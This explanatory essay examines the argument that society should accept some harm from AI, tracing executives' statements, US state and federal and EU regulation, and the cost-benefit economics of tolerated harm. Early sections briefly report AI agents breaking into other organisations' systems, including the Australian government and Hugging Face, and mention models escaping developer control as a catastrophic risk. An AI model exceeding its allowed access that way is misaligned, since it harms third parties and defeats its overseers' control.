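# The argument that society should accept some harm from AI, and the replies to it

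## What Altman said, and what light-touch regulation means

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told Politico's podcast *Decoded* in October 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of artificial intelligence (AI) and people's freedom to use it. Other technology executives had made similar arguments, usually while opposing strict rules. Their claim, called here the acceptable-harm argument, is that society should tolerate some harms from AI because the benefits are larger and because preventing every harm would mean losing them. Critics reply that nobody asked the people who will bear the harms, that the makers of addictive painkillers could have used the same defense, and that whoever causes harm should pay for it.

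### The occasion of the remark

Altman was answering an interviewer who had asked how OpenAI's view of new AI rules differed from that of Anthropic, the rival that makes the Claude models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. The regulator could require tests and audits of AI models, and block or reverse the release of a model that failed them.

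The interview followed a summer of break-ins by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI's models had hacked the Australian government and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic had found four incidents in which its own models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

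Amodei published an essay that month asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. Altman backed him the same day and added that OpenAI would give outside testers the same access as its staff (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Politico the world “should accept some harm from AI”*). So three weeks before Altman asked the world to accept some harm from AI, he had agreed that it was moving too fast. The two positions are compatible, because he told Politico that the harm to accept did not include the gravest dangers, among which he counted losing control of AI.

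Then came the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI.) Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company, alongside executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of its terms, which consist of four layers of checks on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time:

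- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from everyone above.

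The companies also promised to keep their models from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", a clear reference to the events of the summer. None of this created a new legal requirement. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. The text leaves open the possibility that lawmakers will one day turn the measures into law. Amodei, who signed the accord, called it only "a start".

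On 3 December the White House announced that the six companies would each form the internal team and hire the outside auditor by the end of 2026, and would have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. When Altman gave his interview, the companies had promised outside audits but had not yet agreed on a date for hiring the auditors.

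The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* that 73% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 17 to 20 September worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. The results do not show whether those people would give up any of AI's benefits to be safer, the trade Altman was describing.

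### Light-touch regulation, prior approval and liability

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls the accord "deliberately light-touch". Light-touch regulation sets few or no binding requirements before release and relies on voluntary standards, existing law and correcting problems afterwards. Its opposite is prior approval, which bars a company from selling a product until a regulator has tested or licensed it. Most countries require prior approval for new medicines and new airliners. Light-touch regulation is also different from a lack of liability, though people often confuse the two. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened.

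Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that pays household bills. Under prior approval, the company submits the agent to a regulator for testing and can sell it only if it passes. Under light-touch regulation, the company decides for itself when the agent is ready, perhaps after checking it against an industry standard. If the agent then sends customers' money to the wrong accounts, the company fixes it, and officials apply any existing consumer-protection law. Liability law determines who bears the loss, so a customer who lost money can sue, and the company may have to repay the money.

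A government can therefore demand nothing before release and still make the company pay heavily for accidents afterwards. Some economists and lawyers prefer this combination because expecting to pay gives the company a reason to prevent accidents. An argument for light rules before release does not by itself justify light consequences afterwards.

The phrase's present use in American technology policy comes from the internet policy of the 1990s, which combined the two kinds of lightness. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy, an early online service, as the publisher of a libel that a user had posted, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling gave online services a reason not to moderate at all. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, under which a website is not treated as the publisher of what other people post there. The victim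 of a libel can still sue the person who wrote it, but generally not the site that carried it. Congress also included in the section a policy of keeping the internet's free market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

The Clinton administration extended the approach to commerce. Its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which the White House published in July 1997, put the private sector in the lead and urged governments to avoid undue restrictions. Where government had to act, its aim should be a "predictable, minimalist, consistent and simple legal environment". "Minimalist" was the word of the day; "light-touch" became the usual label later. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telecoms, used it in 2017 when it repealed its net neutrality rules and presented the repeal as a return to the policy of the 1990s. (British ministers had used the same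 phrase for their supervision of banks, until the financial crisis of 2008 made it an embarrassment.)

The 1997 framework resembles the 2026 accord in combining a voluntary scheme with a hint of later legislation. On privacy, the Clinton administration asked industry to regulate itself and warned that government might have to step in if self-regulation failed. Congress passed a law on children's online privacy in 1998, but no general privacy law in the following quarter of a century. Such a voluntary scheme can last a long time, though people who admire how the internet developed under the 1990s approach will not see that as a warning.

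Light-touch regulation relies on existing law to deal with harm after the fact, but Section 230 removed part of that law. It is disputed whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the harmful words.

### What binds AI companies now

In the United States, Congress had passed no general law on AI by the time of Altman's interview. It had passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. Older laws on fraud, consumer protection, copyright and defective products also apply to AI companies. Otherwise, federal policy has been voluntary. Under a framework that the White House reviewed with four companies in August, developers can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release (Goryachev, 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*).

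Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in September. Some go far beyond a light touch. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI firms a duty of care, let Washington block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A House draft from June would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House's own proposal would also override them, and it would create no new regulatory body. Overriding state laws matters because the states, above all California, have written most of the existing binding rules.

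California's main statute is Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk with the state, and report critical safety incidents, and it extends protections for whistleblowers. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that only very large projects reach.

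These are legal duties, yet a committee analysis for the California State Assembly (2025) called a draft of the bill "a light-touch approach" because the draft prescribed no particular safety standard. A developer had to explain whether and how it managed catastrophic risks, but the state did not specify how well it had to manage them. In practice, "light-touch" regulation ranges from a promise at the White House to a statute with reporting duties, so two people who both favour it may want quite different laws.

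California has since moved towards stricter regulation. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to include monitoring of models during their development. On 18 September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). Two months later his office announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight.

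The European Union requires more. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses, such as social scoring. Since August 2025 it has also imposed duties on companies that make general-purpose models. Providers of the most powerful ones must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines, and in serious cases it can order a company to withdraw a model from the market. But a company does not need a licence from the EU before it releases a general-purpose model. None of the three jurisdictions requires the kind of prior approval that Amodei proposes.

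### Externalities, bounded risks and catastrophic risks

An externality is a cost that falls on people who neither make nor buy a product. When a bar plays loud music until three in the morning, its owner and customers benefit, while the neighbours lose sleep and get nothing in return. Hugging Face was in the neighbours' position in the summer of 2026, when it suffered a break-in during someone else's test.

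"Bounded risk" is Altman's term for a risk whose size is understood and limited, such as scams or ordinary hacks. For example, banks know roughly what card fraud will cost them next year and set money aside for it, and no single theft brings down the payment system. A risk can be limited without being understood, as when it has stayed small so far but nobody knows why.

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death, serious loss of control over AI, or other irreversible damage. A dam above a town poses a similar risk. It may stand for a century, but if it fails once, compensation and repairs come too late for the people below.

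Lawmakers need a more precise threshold than this, and California has set one. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An analysis for the California State Assembly explains that the harm must arise from a single incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the model must have done: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a crime or cyberattack without meaningful human involvement, or escaped the control of its developer or user.

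The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, as any threshold would be, and an earlier draft set it at 100 people. The requirement that the harm come from a single incident has a larger effect. A million separate scams that cost their victims $2,000 each would add up to $2 billion, yet none would count as catastrophic under the statute. Each scam would look bounded on its own, but people might not consider the total small.

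### Three claims that people run together

Altman's remark, and the argument around it, contain three claims that need separate support.

The claim that some harm from AI is unavoidable is a prediction, and few people on either side deny it. *Sam Altman* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Altman made the same prediction a year earlier, when he told a podcast, "I expect some really bad stuff to happen because of the technology". A tool that writes persuasive letters for charities will write them for swindlers too. But the claim leaves open how much harm there will be, and regulation can still affect that, just as building codes affect the number of fires in a city even though they can't prevent them all.

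The claim that some harm from AI is worth its benefits combines a prediction with a value judgement. Altman expects people to do "orders of magnitude, more good stuff than bad stuff" with AI. Even if he is right, that doesn't settle whether gains to some people can justify losses to others who never agreed to the exchange. The claim also depends on which harms are counted, and Altman excludes catastrophic ones.

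The claim that the law should therefore be light does not follow from the other two claims. Patients accept chemotherapy although its side effects are certain and sometimes fatal, but they still expect a regulator to have approved the drug. Drivers accept that crashes will happen, but their cars must meet safety standards. Anyone who argues for few rules because the benefits are larger must also show that the rules in question would prevent more benefit than harm, and that harms can be corrected soon enough after they occur. The answer may differ from one bill to the next.

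People hold the claims in different combinations. Amodei forecast in a 2024 essay that AI could help to defeat most diseases, and he also wants a regulator that can block releases. Altman holds that some harm is unavoidable and worth accepting, but his position on the law is less clear, because his company signed a voluntary accord and also asked California for a stronger statute. Speaking to Politico, he rejected two alternatives, a world with no hacks, scams or misuse at all and one in which a single laboratory keeps the technology and shares out the gains. Neither resembles the world under SB 53 or an aviation-style regulator, where many scams would continue. Politico reported a related reply from an Anthropic spokesperson, who said the company's proposed rules would apply only to frontier models.

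## The executives' case for accepting some harm

Altman gave Politico two reasons for accepting some harm, and they need different kinds of support. The first is that people will do far more good than bad with AI, so the world is better off with the technology and its abuses than without either. The second is that if only a few people are allowed to use the most capable systems, everyone else loses a say over the future, which Altman considers a serious loss in itself.

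### The trade Altman would refuse

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the guarantee of "zero scams" that Altman turned down would have required severe limits on who may use AI. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so his forecast of "orders of magnitude" more good than bad implies at least a hundred good uses for every bad one. Even if that forecast is right, a count of uses does not measure harm, because one break-in at a hospital can outweigh the good done by a hundred well-drafted letters.

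His point about power, which does not depend on the count, was that shutting people out is also a way for AI to "go horribly wrong", because they would lose "control and agency over the future they should have". He was therefore weighing one danger against another, which is a stronger position than weighing safety against convenience.

Altman's extreme case was control of AI by a single laboratory. According to Stanciuc, Altman said he understood why people who think AI is very dangerous might want this, but he called it "a completely unacceptable trade-off". SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he had voiced the same worry in August. "The right approach is for people to deeply control the future," he told the podcaster David Senra.

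This is a better argument for wide access than for leaving AI companies alone. ChatGPT users have a powerful tool, but OpenAI decides what it does, what it costs and when to withdraw it. Someone who fears that a few companies will control AI might well want more public control over those companies.

His exception for catastrophic risk matches what he had written in September. According to Constantin, he named two ways AI could go very badly and said that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. He added that pacing was not the same as stopping.

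His claim has grown over the years. In 2023 he told Congress that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks". Radical Product's blog post *Why we must acknowledge who benefits from AI and who is harmed* quotes this line with disapproval. By October 2025 he was predicting that "some really bad stuff" would happen, and a year later he was saying what the world should accept. The good record of the early products is weak evidence for the later claims, because the early ChatGPT mostly wrote text, while the agents of 2026 broke into other organisations' computers.

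### Waiting for real harm

Michael Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, put the argument in economic terms at a World Economic Forum meeting in Geneva in May 2023. According to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Economist Warns Bad Actors Will Use AI to Cause Damage* (2023), he was sure that bad actors would use AI to cause "real damage". He said that governments "clearly" had to regulate AI, but he disputed the timing.

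The Sociable's *‘We shouldn’t regulate AI until we see meaningful harm’* quotes him as saying that lawmakers should wait for harm "that is actually happening — not imaginary scenarios". When the moderator, Zain Asher of CNN, asked whether he really meant waiting for harm before regulating, he said yes, because nobody could predict where the problems would be. He gave the example of driving licences, which governments first required after "many dozens" of people had died in car accidents. He thought governments would have botched the rules if they had written them for the first two cars on the road.

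Even after harm has appeared, Schwarz thinks a rule should not prevent $1,000 of harm if it also prevents $1 million of benefit. This is cost-benefit analysis, which judges a rule by adding up its gains and losses in money. *Microsoft’s chief economist is convinced that A.I. will be ‘used by bad actors’* (Prakash, 2023) also quotes his hope that AI would never become as deadly as the internal combustion engine, a comparison that reminded his audience how much harm people already tolerate from a useful machine.

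A person can accept the test without agreeing to wait for harm, since a regulator can estimate harms in advance and compare them with the benefits. Waiting makes sense only if the early harms are small, visible and a fair guide to the later ones. The history of the driving licence is less reassuring than Schwarz made it sound. South Dakota did not require a licence until 1954, more than two decades after road deaths in the United States passed 30,000 a year. Licences alone would not have prevented most of those deaths, but a policy of waiting until harm appears can delay regulation for decades.

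Schwarz argued for waiting to regulate AI until it had done real harm, and he asked whether anybody had yet suffered "at least a thousand dollars" of damage. After the break-ins of summer 2026, somebody surely has, so by his own measure the wait is over. Anyone who repeats his argument now has to rely on the cost-benefit test and apply it to particular rules.

Schwarz did not speak for all of Microsoft. Three weeks later the company's president asked for an American agency to regulate advanced models, with rules similar to banks' safeguards against fraud, as Kahn reported in *Microsoft* (2023). In January 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the forum's Davos meeting that he did not think the world would put up with technology companies that had "not thought through safety, trust, equity". A company can think ahead about safety while lawmakers wait to act, so Nadella's remark need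 not contradict Schwarz, though The Sociable (2024) treats it as a flat contradiction. The president's request for a regulator is harder to reconcile with Schwarz's advice.

### How much safer than a person?

Dara Khosrowshahi, chief executive of Uber, and Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, compared the harm from AI with the harm people already do. At Davos in January 2025, Khosrowshahi said human error would cause a million road deaths worldwide that year, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Technology in the World / Davos 2025* (2025). He said a robot driver would not be texting or watching TikTok, would have ten "eyes", and would train on thousands of lifetimes of driving.

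Khosrowshahi then asked how much better than a human the machine had to be. "Is 10 times better enough? Is 20 times better?" Porat answered that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, were already "meaningfully safer" than human drivers, but that people show "more forgiveness when it's a human driver". Albert Bourla, Pfizer's chief executive, had seen the backlash against his company's Covid vaccine, and he expected the public to magnify every mistake AI made and ignore the bigger mistakes of humans.

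Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in some city, and robot drivers would kill 50 if they did all the driving. A regulator who insists on a tenfold improvement will keep the robots off the road until they would kill only 10 a year. Until then, 50 more people die each year than if the city had switched at once. Deaths caused by the robots would have made the news, but nobody can name the people the robots would have saved. Khosrowshahi's question has force because a very high standard for a new machine can lead to more deaths if the old way of doing things is dangerous.

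Three months later he gave his own figure, saying that driverless cars would have to be around ten times safer than human drivers for people to trust them, as Jones reported in *Uber CEO* (2025). This was a forecast about public opinion, which matters to Uber because the company sells rides in Waymo's cars. The forecast doesn't settle whether the public is right to ask for so much.

Asking whether an AI is safer than a person works well for driving because a robot driver replaces an existing danger, and the same road users are at risk either way. The comparison could also work for medical diagnosis. But it does not work for the hacks and scams that Altman was talking about, because a model that writes fraudulent emails adds to existing fraud instead of replacing a more dangerous human swindler.

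### Learning by release, and the cost of delay

Reid Hoffman, who co-founded LinkedIn and invested early in OpenAI, has made the fullest case for releasing AI early and correcting it once it is in use. In 2023 he told a conference that society would have no cars today if people had considered only the crashes and not the benefits (Sternlicht, 2023, *Reid Hoffman, the cofounder of LinkedIn, says not to ‘fumble the future’*). He developed the idea in a talk recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025). He uses "doomers" for people who want to stop AI, "gloomers" for those who think it inevitable and mostly bad, and "zoomers" for those who want as much of it as possible, as fast as possible. He calls himself a "bloomer", someone who wants to go fast but be "smart about risks".

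His main example was a medical assistant on every smartphone, better than today's average family doctor and costing less than $5 an hour to run. He thought such a product was already in sight. Many people have no doctor, or none at eleven on a Friday night. He said the suffering before the assistant is available is "all on us for not having created it as fast as possible".

Hoffman proposes handling the risks through what he calls iterative deployment, in which companies release a product, watch what happens and improve it. He acknowledged that "some things" would go wrong, but thought it better to learn from them than to try to imagine every failure beforehand.

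He also said that the method had not meant "no regulation" for cars, and gave the example of seat belts, which the industry resisted until the government insisted. The United States began to require belts in new cars in 1968, sixty years after Ford introduced the Model T. Releasing cars did teach people what was wrong with them, but seat belts became standard only when a regulator required them.

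Radical Product extends this objection by arguing that companies make money by releasing products and attracting users, but spend money repairing the harm, so they have little reason to finish the repair. The post's example is Facebook, which helped to incite violence in Myanmar and Ethiopia and has not dealt with the problem effectively. This is a good reason to doubt that companies will correct themselves unprompted, but it is a weaker objection to Hoffman's version, in which government pushes them to do so.

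Hoffman wanted protection against some dangers before they caused harm, including rogue states, terrorists and criminals who might bring down the power grid. He was wary of letting companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone could then adapt it to give advice on making anthrax. He praised President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to share safety-test results with the government. Yet three days before the talk, when an interviewer for Fortune (2025) asked whether it was time to ease up on Biden's "rigorous regulation" of technology, he answered "I do". He evidently wanted lighter regulation that still included a good deal of testing.

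Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, took the point about delay much further. He wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, that any slowing of AI "will cost lives". He called deaths "a form of murder" if AI could have prevented them but someone stopped that AI from existing.

Most moral and legal traditions treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them. Andreessen drops that distinction, which makes a company whose product kills people as guilty as a regulator whose caution leads to deaths. Applied consistently, his principle would require comparing, for each product, the deaths from releasing it with the deaths from delaying it. The comparison might favour speed for a cancer drug and delay for a model that can help design a virus.

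The argument from delay also depends on AI rules being what holds back the benefits. Amodei, who shared the Davos stage with Khosrowshahi and Porat, gave reasons to think that other things often do. He guessed that AI could fit a century of progress in biology into five or ten years, but he expected the physical world, the time it takes to put products into use, and often the law to limit the pace. He noted that "we still need to run clinical trials". A month of safety tests on a new model would add little to a drug trial that lasts for years, though a long wait for approval of a finished medical assistant would matter far more.

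Unlike Altman, Andreessen made no exception for catastrophic harm. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a category error".

### The race with China

That essay said the greatest danger was instead that China would achieve global dominance in AI. If this is right, American restraint prevents little harm, because China will build the same systems anyway, and it creates a new harm by giving China the lead.

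In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with a capable model that it said had cost little to train. *Reid Hoffman's new book touts humanity's 'superagency' over AI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Hoffman took this as proof that the United States must stay ahead. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI was like a football match between America and China in which the European Union wants to be the referee, and said, "The referee never wins." He expected the societies that embraced AI to gain as the early industrial nations had from the Industrial Revolution.

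At a 2025 summit of the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Porat warned that a US rule limiting other countries' access to American AI, combined with China's advances, could undermine America's lead. She said countries that could not get American technology "will find an alternative approach".

Her complaint was about restrictions on selling AI abroad, and a safety test at home might not have the same effect. Amodei agreed at Davos that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states, which might use AI for surveillance and control, but he still wants a regulator that can block releases. Since 2023, China has itself required companies to pass a security assessment and register many public chatbots before launch, although much of what its officials check is political content. The size of any handicap for American companies would therefore depend on how long the American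 tests took.

### The argument set out in full

The executives made these points on different occasions, and none of them has made the whole argument. In its strongest form, the combined argument has nine premises.

| | Premise | Kind | Who has argued for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If many people can use AI, they will do far more good than harm with it. | Factual, with a judgement of what counts as good | Altman, Hoffman, Andreessen |
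| 2 | Nobody can prevent all the harm without severely restricting or delaying AI. | Factual | Altman, Hoffman |
| 3 | Restriction and delay do harm too, including deaths that AI could have prevented. | Factual | Hoffman, Andreessen, Khosrowshahi (on driving) |
| 4 | Harm from withholding AI matters as much as harm from releasing it. | Moral | Andreessen; Hoffman, less bluntly |
| 5 | People are entitled to use powerful AI and to share in deciding the future. | Moral | Altman |
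| 6 | Large gains to some people can justify smaller losses to others. | Moral | Schwarz; Altman by implication |
| 7 | Early harms will be limited, and companies or lawmakers can correct them in time. | Factual | Schwarz, Hoffman |
| 8 | If the United States holds back, China will take the lead, which would be worse. | Factual and moral | Andreessen, Hoffman, Porat (on exports) |
| 9 | Companies and lawmakers can tell catastrophic risks from bounded ones and treat them separately. | Factual | Altman, Hoffman |

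*Conclusion:* society should tolerate bounded harms from AI, and the law should therefore set few or no binding requirements before release to prevent them.

The first six premises support the first half of the conclusion. The second half, about the law, also depends on premise 7, that correction will come in time, and premise 9, that a light rule for scams will not allow a catastrophe. The premise about China strengthens the case for moving quickly, but someone who rejects it can still accept the rest.

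The executives offer the least defence of premise 6, about gains to some and losses to others. Altman spoke of "the world" accepting bad things, as though the world were one person who would both suffer the harm and enjoy the benefit. Schwarz compared dollars of harm with dollars of benefit "to people around the world", without asking whether the same people would receive both. Khosrowshahi needs this premise least, because a road user who faces a slightly dangerous robot would otherwise face a more dangerous human driver.

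### What executives have used it to oppose

In May 2023 Altman himself proposed prior approval, telling a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. But on 8 May 2025 he told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He asked for a single federal framework with a "light touch", and said it was hard to imagine how OpenAI could comply with fifty different sets of state rules. The hearing was about winning the race with China, and he argued against approval more on that basis than by weighing good uses against scams.

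Two weeks later the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped the states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Technology companies and their trade groups had lobbied for the moratorium, arguing that differing state laws would slow American developers. Amodei called the moratorium "far too blunt" in *The New York Times*. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

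The moratorium fits badly with the rest of the executives' case. Schwarz and Hoffman want lawmakers to watch for real harm and then act on it, which is what a state legislature does when it passes a law after its residents have been hurt. The moratorium would have blocked such laws for ten years without putting any federal rule in their place. Congress had not acted, though the moratorium's supporters could reply that it remained free to. The campaign continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the House draft of June 2026 revived the idea of overriding them.

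The industry has also spent heavily on elections. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who later signed the White House accord, were founding backers. The group favours a single national framework over separate state laws. Its first declared target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a safety bill for frontier models. Meta also set up super PACs to influence state politics. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

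In August 2026, however, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request is consistent with what Altman told Politico, since monitoring models during their development is aimed at the catastrophic risks he would not accept and does little about scams. It is harder to reconcile with the campaign against state AI laws. Brockman donated to Leading the Future as a private individual, but a California legislator could fairly wonder whether OpenAI's leaders wanted a stronger state law or none at all.

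## The economics of allowing some harm

The premise that large gains can justify smaller losses comes from economics, where it is stated more exactly than the executives stated it. Economists who study safety generally hold that the best level of harm is above zero, because preventing harm takes money and effort that people could use for other things they value. This reasoning partly supports the acceptable-harm argument, but it also limits how much harm to allow, often more strictly than a company would choose for itself.

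### Safety until it stops paying

The classic treatment is by Guido Calabresi, a Yale law professor who later became a federal judge. In a 1965 article, *The Decision for Accidents*, he observed that almost all societies allow some activities that are certain to cause accidents. In his book *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he proposed that the law should aim to reduce, as far as fairness allows, the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them.

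Calabresi wrote that "our society is not committed to preserving life at any cost," in a passage that Keating (2005) quotes at length in *Pricelessness and Life*. His example was the road tunnel under Mont Blanc, which was built to shorten the journey from Rome to Paris even though people knew that about one man would die for each kilometre of tunnel. Calabresi thought the tunnel might save more lives on the roads than were lost building it, but he denied that such savings explain most of the risks people accept, such as level crossings, which railways have because they are cheap.

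After Calabresi's article came out, a *New York Times* editorial declared that no expenditure on safety was too much. Calabresi was tempted to write to the paper welcoming the news that its delivery trucks would now drive at five miles an hour. He never sent the letter because he thought the newspaper was also right in a way, since people want to believe that life is priceless even while they accept some deaths for the sake of convenience.

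Coleman (2005) writes in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* that Calabresi's goal implies preventing an accident only if prevention costs less than the expected harm, which is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. For example, a guard rail that removes a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $2 million accident saves an expected $20,000, so it is worth building for $10,000 but not for $30,000.

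Let *x* be spending on safety and *H(x)* the expected harm that remains after it. The aim is to minimize *x + H(x)*. A sensible company starts with the precautions that save the most per dollar, so each further dollar tends to save less than the one before. The sum is smallest where one more dollar of spending removes exactly one dollar of expected harm. Some harm usually remains at that point, because the last traces of a risk tend to be the most expensive to remove. Sometimes the best level of harm is zero, as when a harmless substitute costs no more.

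### The price of a small risk

Regulators compare deaths with dollars using the value of a statistical life, the amount they assign to preventing one expected death. The current American figure is $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, according to the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes. It was $9.1 million for 2012.

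Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay or accept for small changes in risk, such as the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. It is not the price of a particular person's life. A 2024 US Coast Guard memo explains an earlier value of $13.2 million as $132 for a risk of 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to remove that risk, they would pay $13.2 million in total to prevent, on average, one death.

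The figure also depends on choices made by officials. In 2024 the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods in the United States, adopted guidance that valued a child's life at twice an adult's. It withdrew the guidance in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026). W. Kip Viscusi, an economist known for his work on these values, had told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach.

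Harm from scams and ordinary hacks is easier to total because much of it is already financial. It is harder to put a figure on lost privacy, or on lost trust in what people read, because neither has an agreed monetary value. Perhaps for such reasons, the Coast Guard tells its economists in the memo not to treat the totals as the only test of whether a regulation is justified.

### A product that passes and an omission that fails

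A hypothetical AI product brings people $5 billion of benefit and causes 200 deaths each year. If each death counts as a $13 million loss, slightly below the current American figure, the yearly harm is $2.6 billion. The benefits exceed the harm by $2.4 billion, so the product passes a cost-benefit test and a ban would leave society worse off.

Now suppose that a safeguard costing $300 million a year would halve the deaths. Preventing those 100 deaths would be worth $1.3 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion, so leaving the safeguard out fails the test that the product passed. The company can truthfully say that its product does more good than harm, but that only compares the product with no product. Anyone deciding on a safety rule has to compare it with a safer version, so the product's net benefit doesn't justify having no rule.

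With two more possible safeguards, the example also shows where prevention should stop.

| Safeguards in place | Extra cost per year | Deaths that remain | Value of the extra deaths avoided | Safety spending plus remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 200 | – | $2.6 billion |
| First | $300 million | 100 | $1.3 billion | $1.6 billion |
| First and second | $500 million | 50 | $650 million | $1.45 billion |
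| All three | $400 million | 25 | $325 million | $1.525 billion |

The total is lowest with two safeguards, which leave 50 people dead each year. An economist would advise against the third, because it costs $400 million and saves $325 million. This is what tolerating some harm means in concrete terms, and many people find it the hardest part of the theory to accept.

The result for the first safeguard is much more secure than the result for the third. The first is worth buying if preventing a death is valued at more than $3 million. The threshold for the third is $16 million, which is not far above the American figure. If the victims were children, the doubled value that the Consumer Product Safety Commission used until February would have justified the third as well. So people can disagree widely about the value of a life and still agree on the cheap precautions.

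Schwarz, Microsoft's chief economist, was cautioning against hasty rules, but a rule requiring the first two safeguards would pass his cost-benefit test.

### Limits that benefits cannot override

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates safety at work, combines this kind of comparison with fixed limits. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a policy document of 2001, the limits refer to one person's chance of being killed in a year:

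- Above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, a risk is unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases.
- Between those limits and 1 in a million, a risk is tolerable if the firm keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.
- Below 1 in a million, a risk is broadly acceptable, and inspectors would not usually ask for more.

HSE has upper limits because a pure comparison of costs and benefits has none. The invented product's cost-benefit total is $2.6 billion however its 200 deaths are distributed. If they fall at random among 10 million people, each person's risk is 1 in 50,000, which is tolerable. But if they fall among 100,000 people who live near an installation that the product controls, each person's risk is 1 in 500, which is twenty times the limit for the public.

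Below the upper limits, British law still gives safety more weight than cost. Since *Edwards v. National Coal Board* in 1949, a firm may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk, according to HSE's guidance. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant that will run for 25 years, with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340. HSE counts each death at £1,336,800, in 2003 prices, and adds smaller sums for the injuries. Because an explosion is so unlikely, the expected harm over the plant's life comes to only £9,283. HSE suggests that the company might reasonably have to spend about ten times as much, or £93,000, to remove the risk.

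Under that approach, a British firm would probably have to install the third safeguard in the table. Its cost is about 1.2 times its benefit, which is hard to call grossly disproportionate.

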